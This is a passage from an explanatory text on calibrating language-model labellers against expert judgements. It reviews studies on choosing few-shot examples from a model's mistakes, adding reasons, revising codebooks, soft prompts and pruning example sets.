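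The algorithm has two versions. The stacked version also adds each mistake to the prompt immediately, so the model can use it when answering later questions. The unstacked version keeps the prompt the same throughout the pass. The algorithm can also make several passes and keep only the items that the model gets wrong every time. Hannan and colleagues also tried taking examples from the items that the model always got right, or from those it answered inconsistently.

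The experiments used two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Gemma-3-4b, and the stronger GPT-5-mini. The main experiments used the stacked version with a single pass. The table gives accuracy and then recall (the share of vulnerable code that the model caught), both in per cent.

| Dataset | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, random examples | Qwen, mistakes | GPT-5-mini, no examples | GPT-5-mini, random examples | GPT-5-mini, mistakes |
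|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul | 50 / 0 | 60 / 30 | 50 / 100 | 59 / 63 | 56 / 37 | 62 / 51 |
| PrimeVul | 50 / 0 | 50 / 23 | 50 / 100 | 54 / 75 | 56 / 60 | 55 / 49 |
| SVEN, C and C++ | 50 / 0 | 49 / 42 | 50 / 100 | 53 / 76 | 60 / 73 | 54 / 56 |
| SVEN, Python | 71 / 43 | 62 / 43 | 50 / 100 | 76 / 84 | 79 / 76 | 78 / 84 |
| NodeMedic, JavaScript | 38 / 16 | 63 / 75 | 72 / 99 | 76 / 91 | 79 / 88 | 77 / 93 |

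On the first three datasets, Qwen labelled practically everything safe without examples and everything vulnerable when the prompt included its own mistakes. Half of the test items in these datasets are vulnerable, so its accuracy was about 50% both times, and its kappa would be about 0. The examples had not helped it distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. On the Python code, where it had been doing reasonably well, adding its mistakes to the prompt lowered its accuracy by 20 points.

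One common measure makes this look like a triumph. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct. A model that answers "yes" to everything on a balanced test has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1}\approx 0.667$$

On DiverseVul, Qwen's F1 rose from 0 to 0.667 while its accuracy stayed at 0.50, as Hannan and colleagues point out. They are more positive about NodeMedic, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.506 to 0.725 and its F1 from 0.574 to 0.840. But 72.5% of the NodeMedic test items are vulnerable, so answering "yes" every time gives exactly those final scores. Gemma's recall was also 1.000, which means it labelled every item vulnerable, the same failure as Qwen's on DiverseVul.

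### Why the mistakes tipped the model over

This probably happened because most of the mistakes came from one class. A model that always answers "no" is wrong only on vulnerable code, so every example drawn from its errors is labelled "yes". A model that can't tell vulnerable code from safe code has little besides the examples to base its answer on, and twenty in a row labelled "yes" suggest that the answer is "yes".

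The unstacked runs allow a test of this. In them, the model saw 20 random examples while the algorithm collected items over five passes. If the items the model always got wrong mostly carried one label, the items it always got right should mostly carry the other, and the two sets should push the model in opposite directions. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable code that each model caught with each set of examples.

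| Dataset | Gemma, always wrong | Gemma, always right | Qwen, always wrong | Qwen, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NodeMedic | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| SVEN, C and C++ | 0 | 96 | 0 | 91 |
| DiverseVul | over 99 | 30 | 98 | 37 |
| PrimeVul | 3 | 89 | 86 | 3 |
| SVEN, Python | 45 | 62 | 72 | 44 |

On every dataset except the Python one, the two sets pull each model strongly in opposite directions. The set that produces the "yes" answers varies. This also fits, because it should depend on the model's initial bias. Hannan and colleagues don't report the mix of labels in the chosen sets, but the accuracy and recall they give for random examples allow a rough estimate. On NodeMedic, about 80% of Gemma's errors were on safe code, so its mistakes would mostly be labelled "no", and using them as examples made it answer "no". On DiverseVul, about 87% of Qwen's errors were on vulnerable code, and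 using its mistakes as examples made it answer "yes".

One-sided mistakes probably explain much of the failure, but some results don't fit. By the same estimate, about two-thirds of Gemma's errors on PrimeVul were on vulnerable code, yet showing it its mistakes made it answer "no". In the stacked version, a model that had shifted to answering "yes" partway through a pass would start making errors on safe code, and those errors should have restored some balance. They didn't with Qwen, and on DiverseVul the stacked version pushed Gemma towards "no", with a recall of only 6%.

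GPT-5-mini's accuracy changed less. Using its own mistakes as examples raised accuracy on all five datasets compared with using no examples, but by only 1 to 2.4 points. That is 14 more correct answers in total out of 855, from a single run. Random examples did better than mistakes on four of the five datasets. The labels in the prompt seem to sway a stronger model less, though in this test it also gained very little from them.

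The experiment's conditions were less favourable than those of the loop in the invented case. Its examples contained only code and a "yes" or "no", without a reason, and no expert removed mislabelled items, which are a known problem in vulnerability datasets. The small models were also close to guessing on most of the C and C++ code, whereas the labeller in the invented case starts with a kappa of 0.67. Examples may well work better when the model can already make the distinction some of the time.

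It still makes sense to count the labels in the example set before using it. The 17 model errors are split almost evenly between harmful replies (9) and harmless ones (8). In Fang and colleagues' study of students' goals, the model scored too high in all seven errors, and examples made from those seven alone could easily have made it score too low.

### Choosing among the mistakes

The simplest remedy is to show the model equal numbers of mistakes with each label. None of Hannan and colleagues' variants does this, so we don't know whether it would have helped Qwen. Balancing also overrepresents a rare label, since half of the examples would be harmful replies even in a dataset where only a fifth of the replies are harmful. The balanced examples may still be irrelevant to the item that the model is labelling.

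Another approach is to choose, for each item, the labelled examples most similar to it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared this with balancing examples across categories on three collections of political texts. On one collection, news reports of political violence in Pakistan in 12 categories, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.55 with the codebook alone. It reached 0.72 with 24 examples, the two most similar from each category, and 0.77 with the 20 most similar overall. Random examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons.

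On the two collections where similar examples helped substantially, a plain vote among their labels, without a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the gain. This would be fine if the team only wanted accurate labels on familiar material, but the most similar examples are a poor guide to a reply unlike anything in the calibration set.

Hannan and colleagues also tried examples similar to the test item, and three ways of combining these with mistakes, meaning examples the model had got wrong. On the Python code, the 20 nearest neighbours raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 76% to 89%, but on PrimeVul, Qwen caught only 6% of the vulnerable code with them. The first combined method uses ten neighbours, five mistakes and five random examples. The second runs Learn-from-Mistakes again for every test item, starting from the item's neighbours and going through the whole training set each time.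 The third goes through only the item's neighbours and keeps those the model gets wrong.

The second and third methods brought the old problem back. With them, Gemma caught at least 93% of the vulnerable code in the three C and C++ datasets, but its accuracy was 50% to 54%. The first method was steadier, but the mistakes it included seem to have contributed little. For all three models, its average accuracy over the five datasets was within one percentage point of the accuracy with neighbours alone.

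A team could also look for items near the boundary between labels, whether or not the model got them wrong. *MarginSel* (Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) first asks the model for every label that might apply. If the model lists both "harmful" and "not harmful" for a new reply, the method picks examples from the training items for which the model also listed both. The method favours items with rarer labels to guard against a one-sided set. On three tasks, including classifying sentiment and distorted thinking in therapy questions, this raised F1 by roughly 2 to 7 points over random examples.

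Boundary items compare less favourably with nearest neighbours than the paper's summary suggests. Across four models, three tasks and five sizes of example set, neighbours scored higher than boundary items alone in 45 of 60 cases. Mixing the two sometimes scored higher than using either alone. For example, with six examples, Phi-3's F1 on medical abstracts was 60.8% using neighbours, 61.4% using boundary items and 64.1% using a mixture.

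The experts' own disagreements also suggest which items are hard. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco estimated how contested each item was in five datasets of toxic language. They then gave six models ten examples per label, chosen from the most contested items, from items of middling ambiguity, or at random. Average macro-F1 was 0.683 with the middling items, 0.681 with the most contested and about 0.67 with random ones, so the choice hardly mattered. Having examples at all mattered much more, since the average without any was about 0.57. Some of that gain came from better formatting, because models without examples often failed to answer in the required form.

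"Middling ambiguity" also overstates how ambiguous these examples were. The researchers measured ambiguity by entropy, which for two labels runs from 0, when the answer is certain, to 0.69, when both labels are equally likely. They took the middling items from around the median, which was below 0.08 in four of the five datasets, so most of these examples were clear cases. The most contested items did no better as examples than clear ones, which is mildly encouraging for a team that has kept its five unsettled replies out of the prompt.

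*PrivacyAlign* provides some more direct evidence for the method. As the prompt included more human annotations, judges' labels came closer to the reference and every pair of judges agreed more with each other. But the annotated examples were not selected from judges' mistakes, so the result supports putting human judgements in the prompt without showing whether corrected mistakes make better examples than other labelled items.

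The team in the invented case can test this by comparing its 17 corrected mistakes with 17 calibration items drawn at random, and with the 17 nearest neighbours of each reply, using the same codebook and hiding each item's own example as before. If the random examples do just as well, the hours spent on the 26 disagreements will have produced four corrected labels and a list of five gaps in the codebook, but no better a prompt than random selection would have.

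## What to feed back: labels, reasons or rules

For each of the model's 17 errors, the team must decide what to put in the prompt. It could show the case with only the experts' label, add a reason, or leave the case out and write a general rule into the codebook. The choice affects how far the correction generalises beyond that case.

### One correction in four forms

In the blood pressure case, the chatbot agreed that a user with normal readings could stop taking their tablets. The team could write the correction as a label, a reason or a rule.

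| Form | What the team adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare label | The exchange and "harmful advice" |
| Label with the expert's reason | The exchange, "harmful advice" and "The readings may be normal because of the tablets, and the reply never mentions a doctor." |
| Label with a model-written reason | The exchange, "harmful advice" and "Stopping blood pressure medication suddenly can cause a dangerous rebound." |
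| Rule | "Label a reply harmful if it approves of stopping a prescribed medicine without telling the user to ask a doctor." |

The bare label takes no extra work, but the model has to infer what was wrong with the reply. It could infer that the fault was congratulating the user, or discussing medicines at all. The expert's reason rules out those readings. The model's reason is medically sound, but the experts chose the label for a different reason. A labeller that relied on the model's reason might approve a reply telling the user to halve the dose for two weeks and then stop, which the experts would still call harmful.

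The rule covers the most cases, including insulin and antidepressants, without an example of either. But a reply agreeing that someone can stop using a prescribed skin cream now that the rash has gone would also fail under it, and the experts would probably accept that reply. The worked example doesn't settle how to label the skin cream case.

A team can also use a rule and an example together. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) includes a prompt that produces both from one correction. When a judge makes a mistake, the language model DeepSeek receives the question, the chatbot's answer, the wrong judgement and a human expert's feedback. It then writes a general principle and a short worked example with the correct judgement. The principle becomes one of the judge's standing rules only if a check finds no conflict with the existing ones. This check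 is sensible because each principle comes from a single case.

### What a reason adds to a label

*AnnoLLM* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called "explain-then-annotate", in which the model writes the reasons. GPT-3.5 was given a few correctly labelled examples and asked to explain why each label was right, and its explanations were then added to the labelling prompt. When judging whether a keyword was relevant to a search query, GPT-3.5 got 70.0% of the test items right with no examples, 67.8% with eight examples that had only labels, and 75.6% with four explained ones. Crowd workers got 71.5%. Explanations also helped GPT-3.5 judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences (69.2% against 66.4%), but made little difference on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

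GPT-3.5 needed the correct labels to write useful explanations. When the researchers withheld them, accuracy on the keyword task fell by about 3 points, and all five of its explanations for one of the four examples were wrong. A team that has a model write the explanations should therefore give it the experts' labels, although it may then write an equally fluent explanation for a label that an expert got wrong.

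Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared human and model-written reasons in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, using a set-up close to the invented case. For each model, they collected items it had got wrong and put six of them in the prompt with the correct answers. Each reason was written by a person, the model under test, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, and every writer had the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B). The last column is for a prompt that contains no examples and asks the model to reason step by step.

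| Task | Bare labels | Human reasons | GPT-4o-mini's reasons | o3-mini's reasons | Model's own reasons | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 71.1 | 59.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 | 55.6 | 75.2 |
| Judging causes in a story | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
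| Logical expressions | 67.1 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 | 87.7 | 80.6 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 80.9 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help on the classification tasks, especially when an outside model writes them. But the big gains are on sarcasm and logic, where step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal even without examples. The prompts with explanations also had the model write its own, so part of the gain over bare labels probably came from writing an explanation rather than from the ones provided. On the two tasks with human-written explanations, these changed accuracy by −1.8 and +0.2 points.

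The content of a reason can still matter. In a further test, Dhaini and colleagues gave each example a reason from another example in the same dataset. On e-SNLI, mismatching the human reasons lowered accuracy by 10.6 points to about 66%, below the score for labels alone. On ECQA, the mismatch made no difference. At least on some tasks, then, wrong reasons can lower accuracy more than right ones raise it.

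These results may understate how much expert reasons help in calibration. The benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, which the models had already acquired in training, so human reasons could add little. But a team's codebook can contain distinctions that no model could infer on its own.

### Turning labelled cases into a codebook

The 2026 tutoring study by He and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *AnnoLLM*, involved distinctions of that kind. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates had defined 29 tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or praising a student's effort. The researchers had six models from different companies label 6,595 tutor utterances using the earliest version of the teachers' codebook. The teachers had never seen these utterances, so there were no correct labels to compare with, and the researchers looked for utterances on which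 the models disagreed.

They measured disagreement by vote entropy. If $n$ models label utterance $u$, and a share $p_c$ of them choose label $c$, then

$$D(u)=\frac{-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

$D(u)$ is 0 when all the models give the same label and 1 when each gives a different one. Suppose three of six models give the label "hint" and three give "giving the answer". The numerator is then 1 and the denominator is $\log_2 6\approx 2.58$, so $D(u)\approx 0.39$. A split of five to one gives 0.25, and a split of four, one and one gives 0.48. The last is higher than the even split because the measure rises with the number of different labels as well as the closeness of the vote. With only two labels, as in the harmful-advice project, $D(u)$ for six models cannot exceed 0.39, so a higher cut-off borrowed from a task with 30 labels would miss every disagreement.

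Vote entropy finds difficult items. On 825 utterances that the experts had already labelled, the majority vote of three models was less accurate when they disagreed more. But vote entropy misses mistakes that all the models share, which the comparison with expert labels in the invented case can catch.

The researchers ranked the tutoring moves by average entropy and used the ranking to choose 12 moves for each of three kinds of expert feedback.

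- In codebook verifying, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed changes to the codebook based on the contested utterances, and the experts accepted, edited or rejected them.
- In question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol turned the disagreements into six questions about each move, such as where it ends and a similar move begins. The experts answered without seeing the utterances, and the model revised the codebook from their answers.
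- In rationale labelling, each expert labelled 60 contested utterances and gave a written reason for each label, without seeing what the models had chosen. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the 120 labels and reasons to rewrite 24 codebook entries.

For rationale labelling, the researchers chose utterances mainly to cover as many competing labels as possible, and used entropy to break ties.

The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models use it to label 4,032 other utterances whose labels the experts had agreed on. They combined the six votes in eight ways and averaged the results, so the accuracies below describe a panel of models, not a single labeller.

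| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 53.1% | none |
| Codebook verifying, best version | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Question answering, best version | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Rationale labelling | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | about 300 hours for the whole project |

Having experts verify the model's guesses achieved almost nothing. The model had no information about which side of a boundary the experts favoured, and the experts don't seem to have corrected enough of the resulting errors when they read its guesses. Rationale labelling helped most where the models had disagreed most. On the ten most contested labels, the weighted F1 score (an average over labels that gives common ones more weight) rose from 0.295 to 0.568, while on the ten least contested it rose from 0.660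 to 0.727.

Comparing 3 hours with 300 exaggerates the difference in effort. The experts gave their feedback after the six months, when they already knew the codebook and its difficulties thoroughly, and the 300 hours included labelling the data as well as revising the codebook. The experts also verified first, then answered questions, then labelled, so practice may have favoured labelling. Coverage mattered too, as question answering rose from 58.0% to 60.5% when the model could revise 25 entries instead of 12.

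Both experts rated question answering the most demanding method, giving it 7 out of 7 for mental effort, against an average of 3.5 for rationale labelling. They also said it did more to help them notice new distinctions, and they expected it to produce a slightly better codebook. A team that asked its experts which method to use might therefore have chosen question answering, even though it was less accurate.

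GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the entries under instructions to take every criterion from a reason an expert had written. It could also quote contested utterances as borderline cases, with a short note on each, so the most successful codebook mixed rules with brief examples. The study did not test labels without reasons, or putting the labelled cases directly into the prompt. It is still good evidence that experts convey more by judging real cases than by editing a model's draft.

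The team in the invented case could compare rules with worked examples by having a model write rules from the team's 17 corrections. The team can hide a worked example while the model labels that item, but it can't do the same with a rule that draws on several items. Instead, it could have the model write rules from half of the errors and check whether they correct the other half.

### Revising the prompt without new expert judgements

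Automatic prompt optimisers have a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and keep the versions that score best. They normally need correct labels for the scoring. In a preliminary experiment, He and colleagues ran two of them using labels on which the models agreed instead. On a separate set of 586 utterances, the resulting codebooks reached 48.7% and 51.2%, compared with 55.0% for the initial codebook. This isn't very surprising, since labels the models agree on give little information about where the experts would differ from them.

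Simulating the experts didn't work well either. The researchers took 336 utterances on which the two experts had at first disagreed, gave each expert's label to a separate copy of GPT-4o, and had the copies debate. The copies reached the experts' eventual consensus only 52.1% of the time.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that elaborating a rubric can also make grading worse (*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND). They started with a single prompt containing the human graders' rubric. They then tried splitting the rubric into separate criteria or items, having a model rewrite it in more detail, and using DSPy, a program that searches for better wording and examples. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error compared with expert grades, as a percentage of the grading scale.

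| Material graded | Single rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten rubric | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| Chatbot replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |

The single rubric had the lowest or joint-lowest error in 15 of 20 cases across five models and these four tasks. The main exception was the biology answers, where checking one item at a time helped the weaker models. For example, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

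The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from changing the model, not the prompt, because the baseline graders were weaker models that used the same single rubric. The comparison between prompts is more useful here, but it also has limits. Dev and colleagues tuned DSPy on synthetic answers, which GPT-4.1 wrote and another model graded before a human check, and they blame its poor results on overfitting to those answers. They tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which are now old.

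None of the elaborate methods had access to experts' corrections of the grader's mistakes. The results are therefore evidence against adding detail for its own sake, but give little reason to avoid adding rules or examples that come from experts. In the tutoring study, too, revisions helped when experts had supplied new judgements or answers, and did little or nothing when a model only reworked what it already had.

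### Boundaries fixed in training

A rule can be new, clear and correct and still have little effect, because a strong model has already learned in training what counts as unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a written policy can change what 13 judges label unsafe. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety labelling. Under the standard policy, a user's request was unsafe if it contained serious material in one of five categories, such as self-harm or misinformation.

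Removing this policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by at most about 2 points. The judges evidently had a similar policy already, so their agreement with human labels didn't show that they were following the written one. A team can run the same check by labelling the calibration set once without the codebook. If agreement stays the same, the codebook isn't contributing anything yet.

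The researchers then changed the policy. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. A stricter version made any mention of the five categories unsafe, so even asking where to find resources on self-harm counted as unsafe. The new policies required changing over 15% of the labels on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

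The judges hadn't simply misunderstood the new definitions. When the researchers called the labels "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety, but kept the definitions otherwise the same, the judges changed more than twice as many labels, though still too few. Most judges also had no trouble applying an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya mislabelled 15% to 45% of the items that were unsafe in the ordinary sense but safe under the sports policy.

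If the team's codebook counted any advice on doses as harmful, even the correct suggestion of 400 mg of ibuprofen for a headache, the model would probably keep labelling such replies harmless. Neutral label names would be easy to try, and changing the model might also help. Judges that adapted well to one altered policy tended to adapt well to the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65), but they weren't reliably the ones that agreed best with humans under the standard policy. Choosing a labeller by its initial agreement alone could therefore mean choosing one that is hard to correct.

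Judges improved more when the prompt supplied information they lacked. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests around slang and events from after July 2024, and explained the unfamiliar term in the prompt. This raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about a tenth. Similar explanations brought no consistent gain on the multilingual requests, probably because most judges already had this information. By analogy, a correction explaining that two medicines interact dangerously may work better than one telling the model to be stricter about advice it would otherwise accept.

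The experiment used written policies, and worked examples might change a judge's labels more. But when Casanova and colleagues gave their models both definitions and examples, most of the confident errors remained. However, the experiment's altered policies were designed to conflict with ordinary ideas of safety, and most codebooks require a smaller shift.

### Soft prompts

Expert labels can also change a labeller without anyone putting the lesson into words. A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else. Soft prompt tuning places some extra lists, which correspond to no word, in front of the real ones. The model then receives

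$$(p_1,\dots,p_m,\;e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

where the $e$'s are the embeddings of the written prompt and the $p$'s make up the soft prompt, $P$. Training adjusts only $P$, to make the human label $y$ for each item $x$ more probable. In other words, it lowers the sum of $-\log p_{\theta,P}(y\mid x)$ over the labelled items, while the model's own weights, $\theta$, stay fixed.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts of 32 such lists on 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. On 1,941 further replies, soft prompts combined with a short written rubric agreed better with the human ratings than the rubric alone for all four models and all three qualities. The combination also did better than the full guideline the human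 annotators had used.

Some of the gains were very large because the models started so badly. On bias, Krippendorff's alpha for Qwen 3.5 0.8B rose from −0.76 to 0.75, but with the short rubric the model had given most replies one of the two lowest scores. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the scale. Its alpha was −0.54 with the short rubric, 0.64 with the full guideline and about 0.75 with a soft prompt, so most of the improvement came from clearer written instructions.

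The largest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, agreed with the human ratings better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. But the two GPT models had only the short rubric, without the guideline or worked examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether a tuned small model would beat a strong one calibrated through its prompt.

Soft prompts also captured more of the task in some models than in others. When Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B scored slightly better, though they had also changed how they extracted its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B's alpha for toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58. The toxicity prompts partly transferred to ToxiGen, a dataset of isolated statements, where the best alpha was 0.62.

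Soft prompts are hardly an option yet for the team with 200 calibration items. The study used nearly fifty times as many labels and didn't test whether a few hundred would be enough. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give for their best models, and the researchers trained a separate soft prompt for each model and each quality. Anyone who reads the worked example about the tablets can object to its label or its reason, but no one can detect the effect of an expert's mistake by reading the 32 lists of numbers that make up a soft prompt.

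## Pruning the example set

Suppose the loop ends with all 17 of the model's corrected errors in the prompt as worked examples. Each takes about 600 tokens, so the model processes about 10,200 tokens of examples for every reply it labels. Cutting the set to six examples would reduce that to 3,600, saving about 660 million tokens over 100,000 replies. The saving in money may be proportionally smaller, since many companies charge less for the start of a prompt if it stays the same between calls.

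Pruning has benefits besides saving tokens. Some examples are redundant, because two or three may make the same point about stopping medicines. Others conflict, as when an example that corrects the label on a reply about insulin leads the labeller to mislabel one about vitamins. A shorter set also makes it easier for the team to find the cause when the labeller does something odd. The 17 examples run to roughly 7,500 words, and six would take fewer than 3,000.

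Extra examples can sharply reduce a weak model's accuracy. In *DiffuMask*, Zheng, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B sort news articles into four topics. Its accuracy was 80.3% with a one-shot prompt of 227 tokens, 61.8% with a five-shot prompt of 1,144 tokens, and 25.4% with a twenty-shot prompt of about 4,600 tokens, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy also fell between one and five shots on two other classification tasks. A stronger model is unlikely to lose this much accuracy, but a team can't assume that an unhelpful example is harmless.

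### Backward elimination

Backward elimination starts from the full set of examples and removes one at a time. Let $A(S)$ be the number of calibration items on which the model matches the experts when prompted with the example set $S$, with each item's own example hidden as before.

1. The team decides on a tolerance $t$, the number of matches it is willing to lose in total. It then labels the calibration set with the full example set $S_0$ and counts the matches, $A(S_0)$.
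2. It leaves out each remaining example $e$ in turn, relabels the calibration set and records $A(S\setminus\{e\})$.
3. It finds the example whose absence costs the fewest matches.
4. If the count without that example is at least $A(S_0)-t$, the team removes it for good and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

In the invented case, the model matched the experts on 178 of the 200 replies before it had any examples. Suppose it matches them on 188 with all 17 examples, and the team will accept two fewer matches after pruning.

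| Examples in the prompt | Matches out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 188 |
| 14 | 189 |
| 10 | 188 |
| 6 | 186 |
| 5 (best available removal) | 183 |

The count rises at first because one of the discarded examples had been causing the labeller to mislabel the vitamins reply. With six examples left, the count is 186, the minimum allowed. Removing any one of them would lower it to 183 or less, so the team keeps all six.

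The floor has to stay tied to the number of matches with the full set. If the team allowed two lost matches in every round, it could lose 22 over 11 rounds, and the labeller would end up worse than it was with no examples. A separate limit on missed harm is also sensible, because two lost matches in total might both be dangerous replies that the labeller no longer catches.

Each item's own example is hidden when the model labels that item, so any drop in agreement after removing an example comes from other replies. If those examples were visible, the model would probably no longer match the experts on the tablets reply once the tablets example was removed, and every example would look worth keeping.

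Pruning can remove examples that are needed for rare cases. Only one of the 200 replies may involve two medicines that interact dangerously. Removing that example changes no other label, so it will be among the first pruned. But if one reply in 200 involves such an interaction, the full dataset contains about 500 of them. The team could exempt such examples from pruning or add a rule for these cases to the codebook.

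Pruning the set from 17 examples to six, and confirming that none of the six can be removed, takes 138 trial prompts, compared with 131,072 for trying every possible subset. Testing each of the 138 prompts on 200 replies produces 27,600 labels and uses about 190 million tokens of examples. Pruning is well worth this for labelling 100,000 replies, but for fewer than about 29,000 it would use more tokens than it saved.

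### Telling a real loss from noise

Suppose that removing one example lowers the count from 188 to 186. If the two counts came from separate samples of 200 replies, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 percentage points, and a drop of one point would mean nothing. But both prompts label the same replies, so the team can compare them reply by reply and ignore every reply on which nothing changed. If $b$ replies went from a match to a mismatch and $c$ went the other way, the change in agreement is $(c-b)/n$, and its standard error is roughly

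$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

This is 0.7 points with two matches lost and none gained, and 2.3 points with 12 lost and 10 gained. The total falls by two in both cases, but in the second, removing the example changed 22 labels, so the example was affecting many more replies than the totals suggest.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise, but 200 items are still too few to settle a difference this small. If a removal had no real effect on accuracy but changed two labels, both changes would be losses one time in four. Six losses and no gains would happen only one time in 64. Many of the 138 trials will therefore look harmless or harmful by chance, and because the team keeps the best result in each round, the count for the final set will tend to be a little too high. It also helps to label the calibration set twice with the same prompt. If three labels change between the two runs, the team can't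 attribute a loss of two to the removal of an example.

### Why two "useless" examples may both matter

Suppose the tablets example and an insulin example each teach the model to flag replies that approve of stopping a prescribed medicine. The model labels three other replies correctly if either example is in the prompt, but gets all three wrong if both are missing. Removing just one of the two doesn't lower accuracy, so each scores zero when the team tests the effect of removing it. If the team then removed every example that scored zero, it would remove both, and the model would mislabel the three replies.

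*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same weakness in leave-one-out scores for the parts of a neural network: when either of two parts is enough, both score zero. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each part contributes over every order in which the parts could be added. Here, whichever of the two examples is added first contributes three correct labels and the other contributes none, so each gets 1.5. Calculating the value exactly requires scoring every subset, which again means 131,072 prompts for 17 examples. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which estimates these values by sampling, found leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust.

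Backward elimination handles the tablets and insulin examples without Shapley values, because it retests every remaining example after each removal. Once the insulin example is gone, removing the tablets example reduces the number of matches by three.

The procedure can also make the opposite mistake and keep a pair of examples that the prompt doesn't need. Suppose the tablets example biases the model against any reply about stopping a treatment, and another example, in which it was fine to stop using a skin cream, offsets that bias. Removing either one alone might spoil several labels, even if removing both would spoil almost none. Because the procedure never removes two at once, it would keep both. With six examples left, the team can try removing each of the 15 possible pairs.

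### Gates's rule

Pruning of this kind is nearly as old as the condensed nearest neighbour rule, which stores only the items a classifier gets wrong. Gates (1972), in *The reduced nearest neighbor rule*, added a step that takes each stored item in turn and discards it if the remaining ones still label every training item correctly.

In the earlier example with six replies on a line, the first three harmless and the last three harmful, the condensed rule stored replies 1, 4 and 3. Gates's rule first checks whether reply 1 can be discarded. Without it, reply 3 is the nearest stored item to 1, 2 and 3, and reply 4 is the nearest to 4, 5 and 6, so every label is still right and reply 1 is discarded. Replies 3 and 4 both stay, because if either were discarded, every reply would get the same label. The condensed rule would have found the same two-item store if it had started with 3 and then 4.

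Backward elimination differs from Gates's rule in two ways. Gates's rule discards the first item it can, whereas backward elimination tries removing each item and discards the one whose removal does the least harm. Gates's rule also allows no errors, which would rarely suit a language model because its labels can change for reasons that have little to do with the example removed.

### Comparing what each example covers

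A method that takes less compute tests each example alone. Tang and Dong (2024), in *Demonstration Notebook*, define a demonstration's coverage set as the questions a model answers correctly with its help. If one demonstration's coverage set lies inside another's, they remove the demonstration with the smaller set.

The team needs 17 prompts with one example each. These use about 2 million tokens of examples, roughly 1% of what backward elimination uses. If the insulin example gives correct labels on 180 replies, and the tablets example gives correct labels on those 180 and three more, the team removes the insulin example.

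The rule is fragile because a single stray label can stop one set from fitting inside another. It also fails to remove an example when two others together cover everything it covers. The rule suits Tang and Dong's system better than the team's prompt, because their system picks one demonstration for each question, so the demonstrations it prunes are never used together.

Tang and Dong report results on reasoning problems and summarisation, but not on labelling. With their method, GPT-3.5 averaged 80.6% over eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 75.8% for the next-best method. That gain comes from the whole system, which also writes its own demonstrations and trains a selector to choose among them. They did not test the pruning rule separately.

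### Removing examples at random

Before trusting any pruning method, the team should compare it with removing examples at random. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a pruner that cut prompts from 32 examples to about 10. The pruner raised average accuracy from 74.42% to 75.32%, and removing the same number of examples at random raised it to 75.33%.

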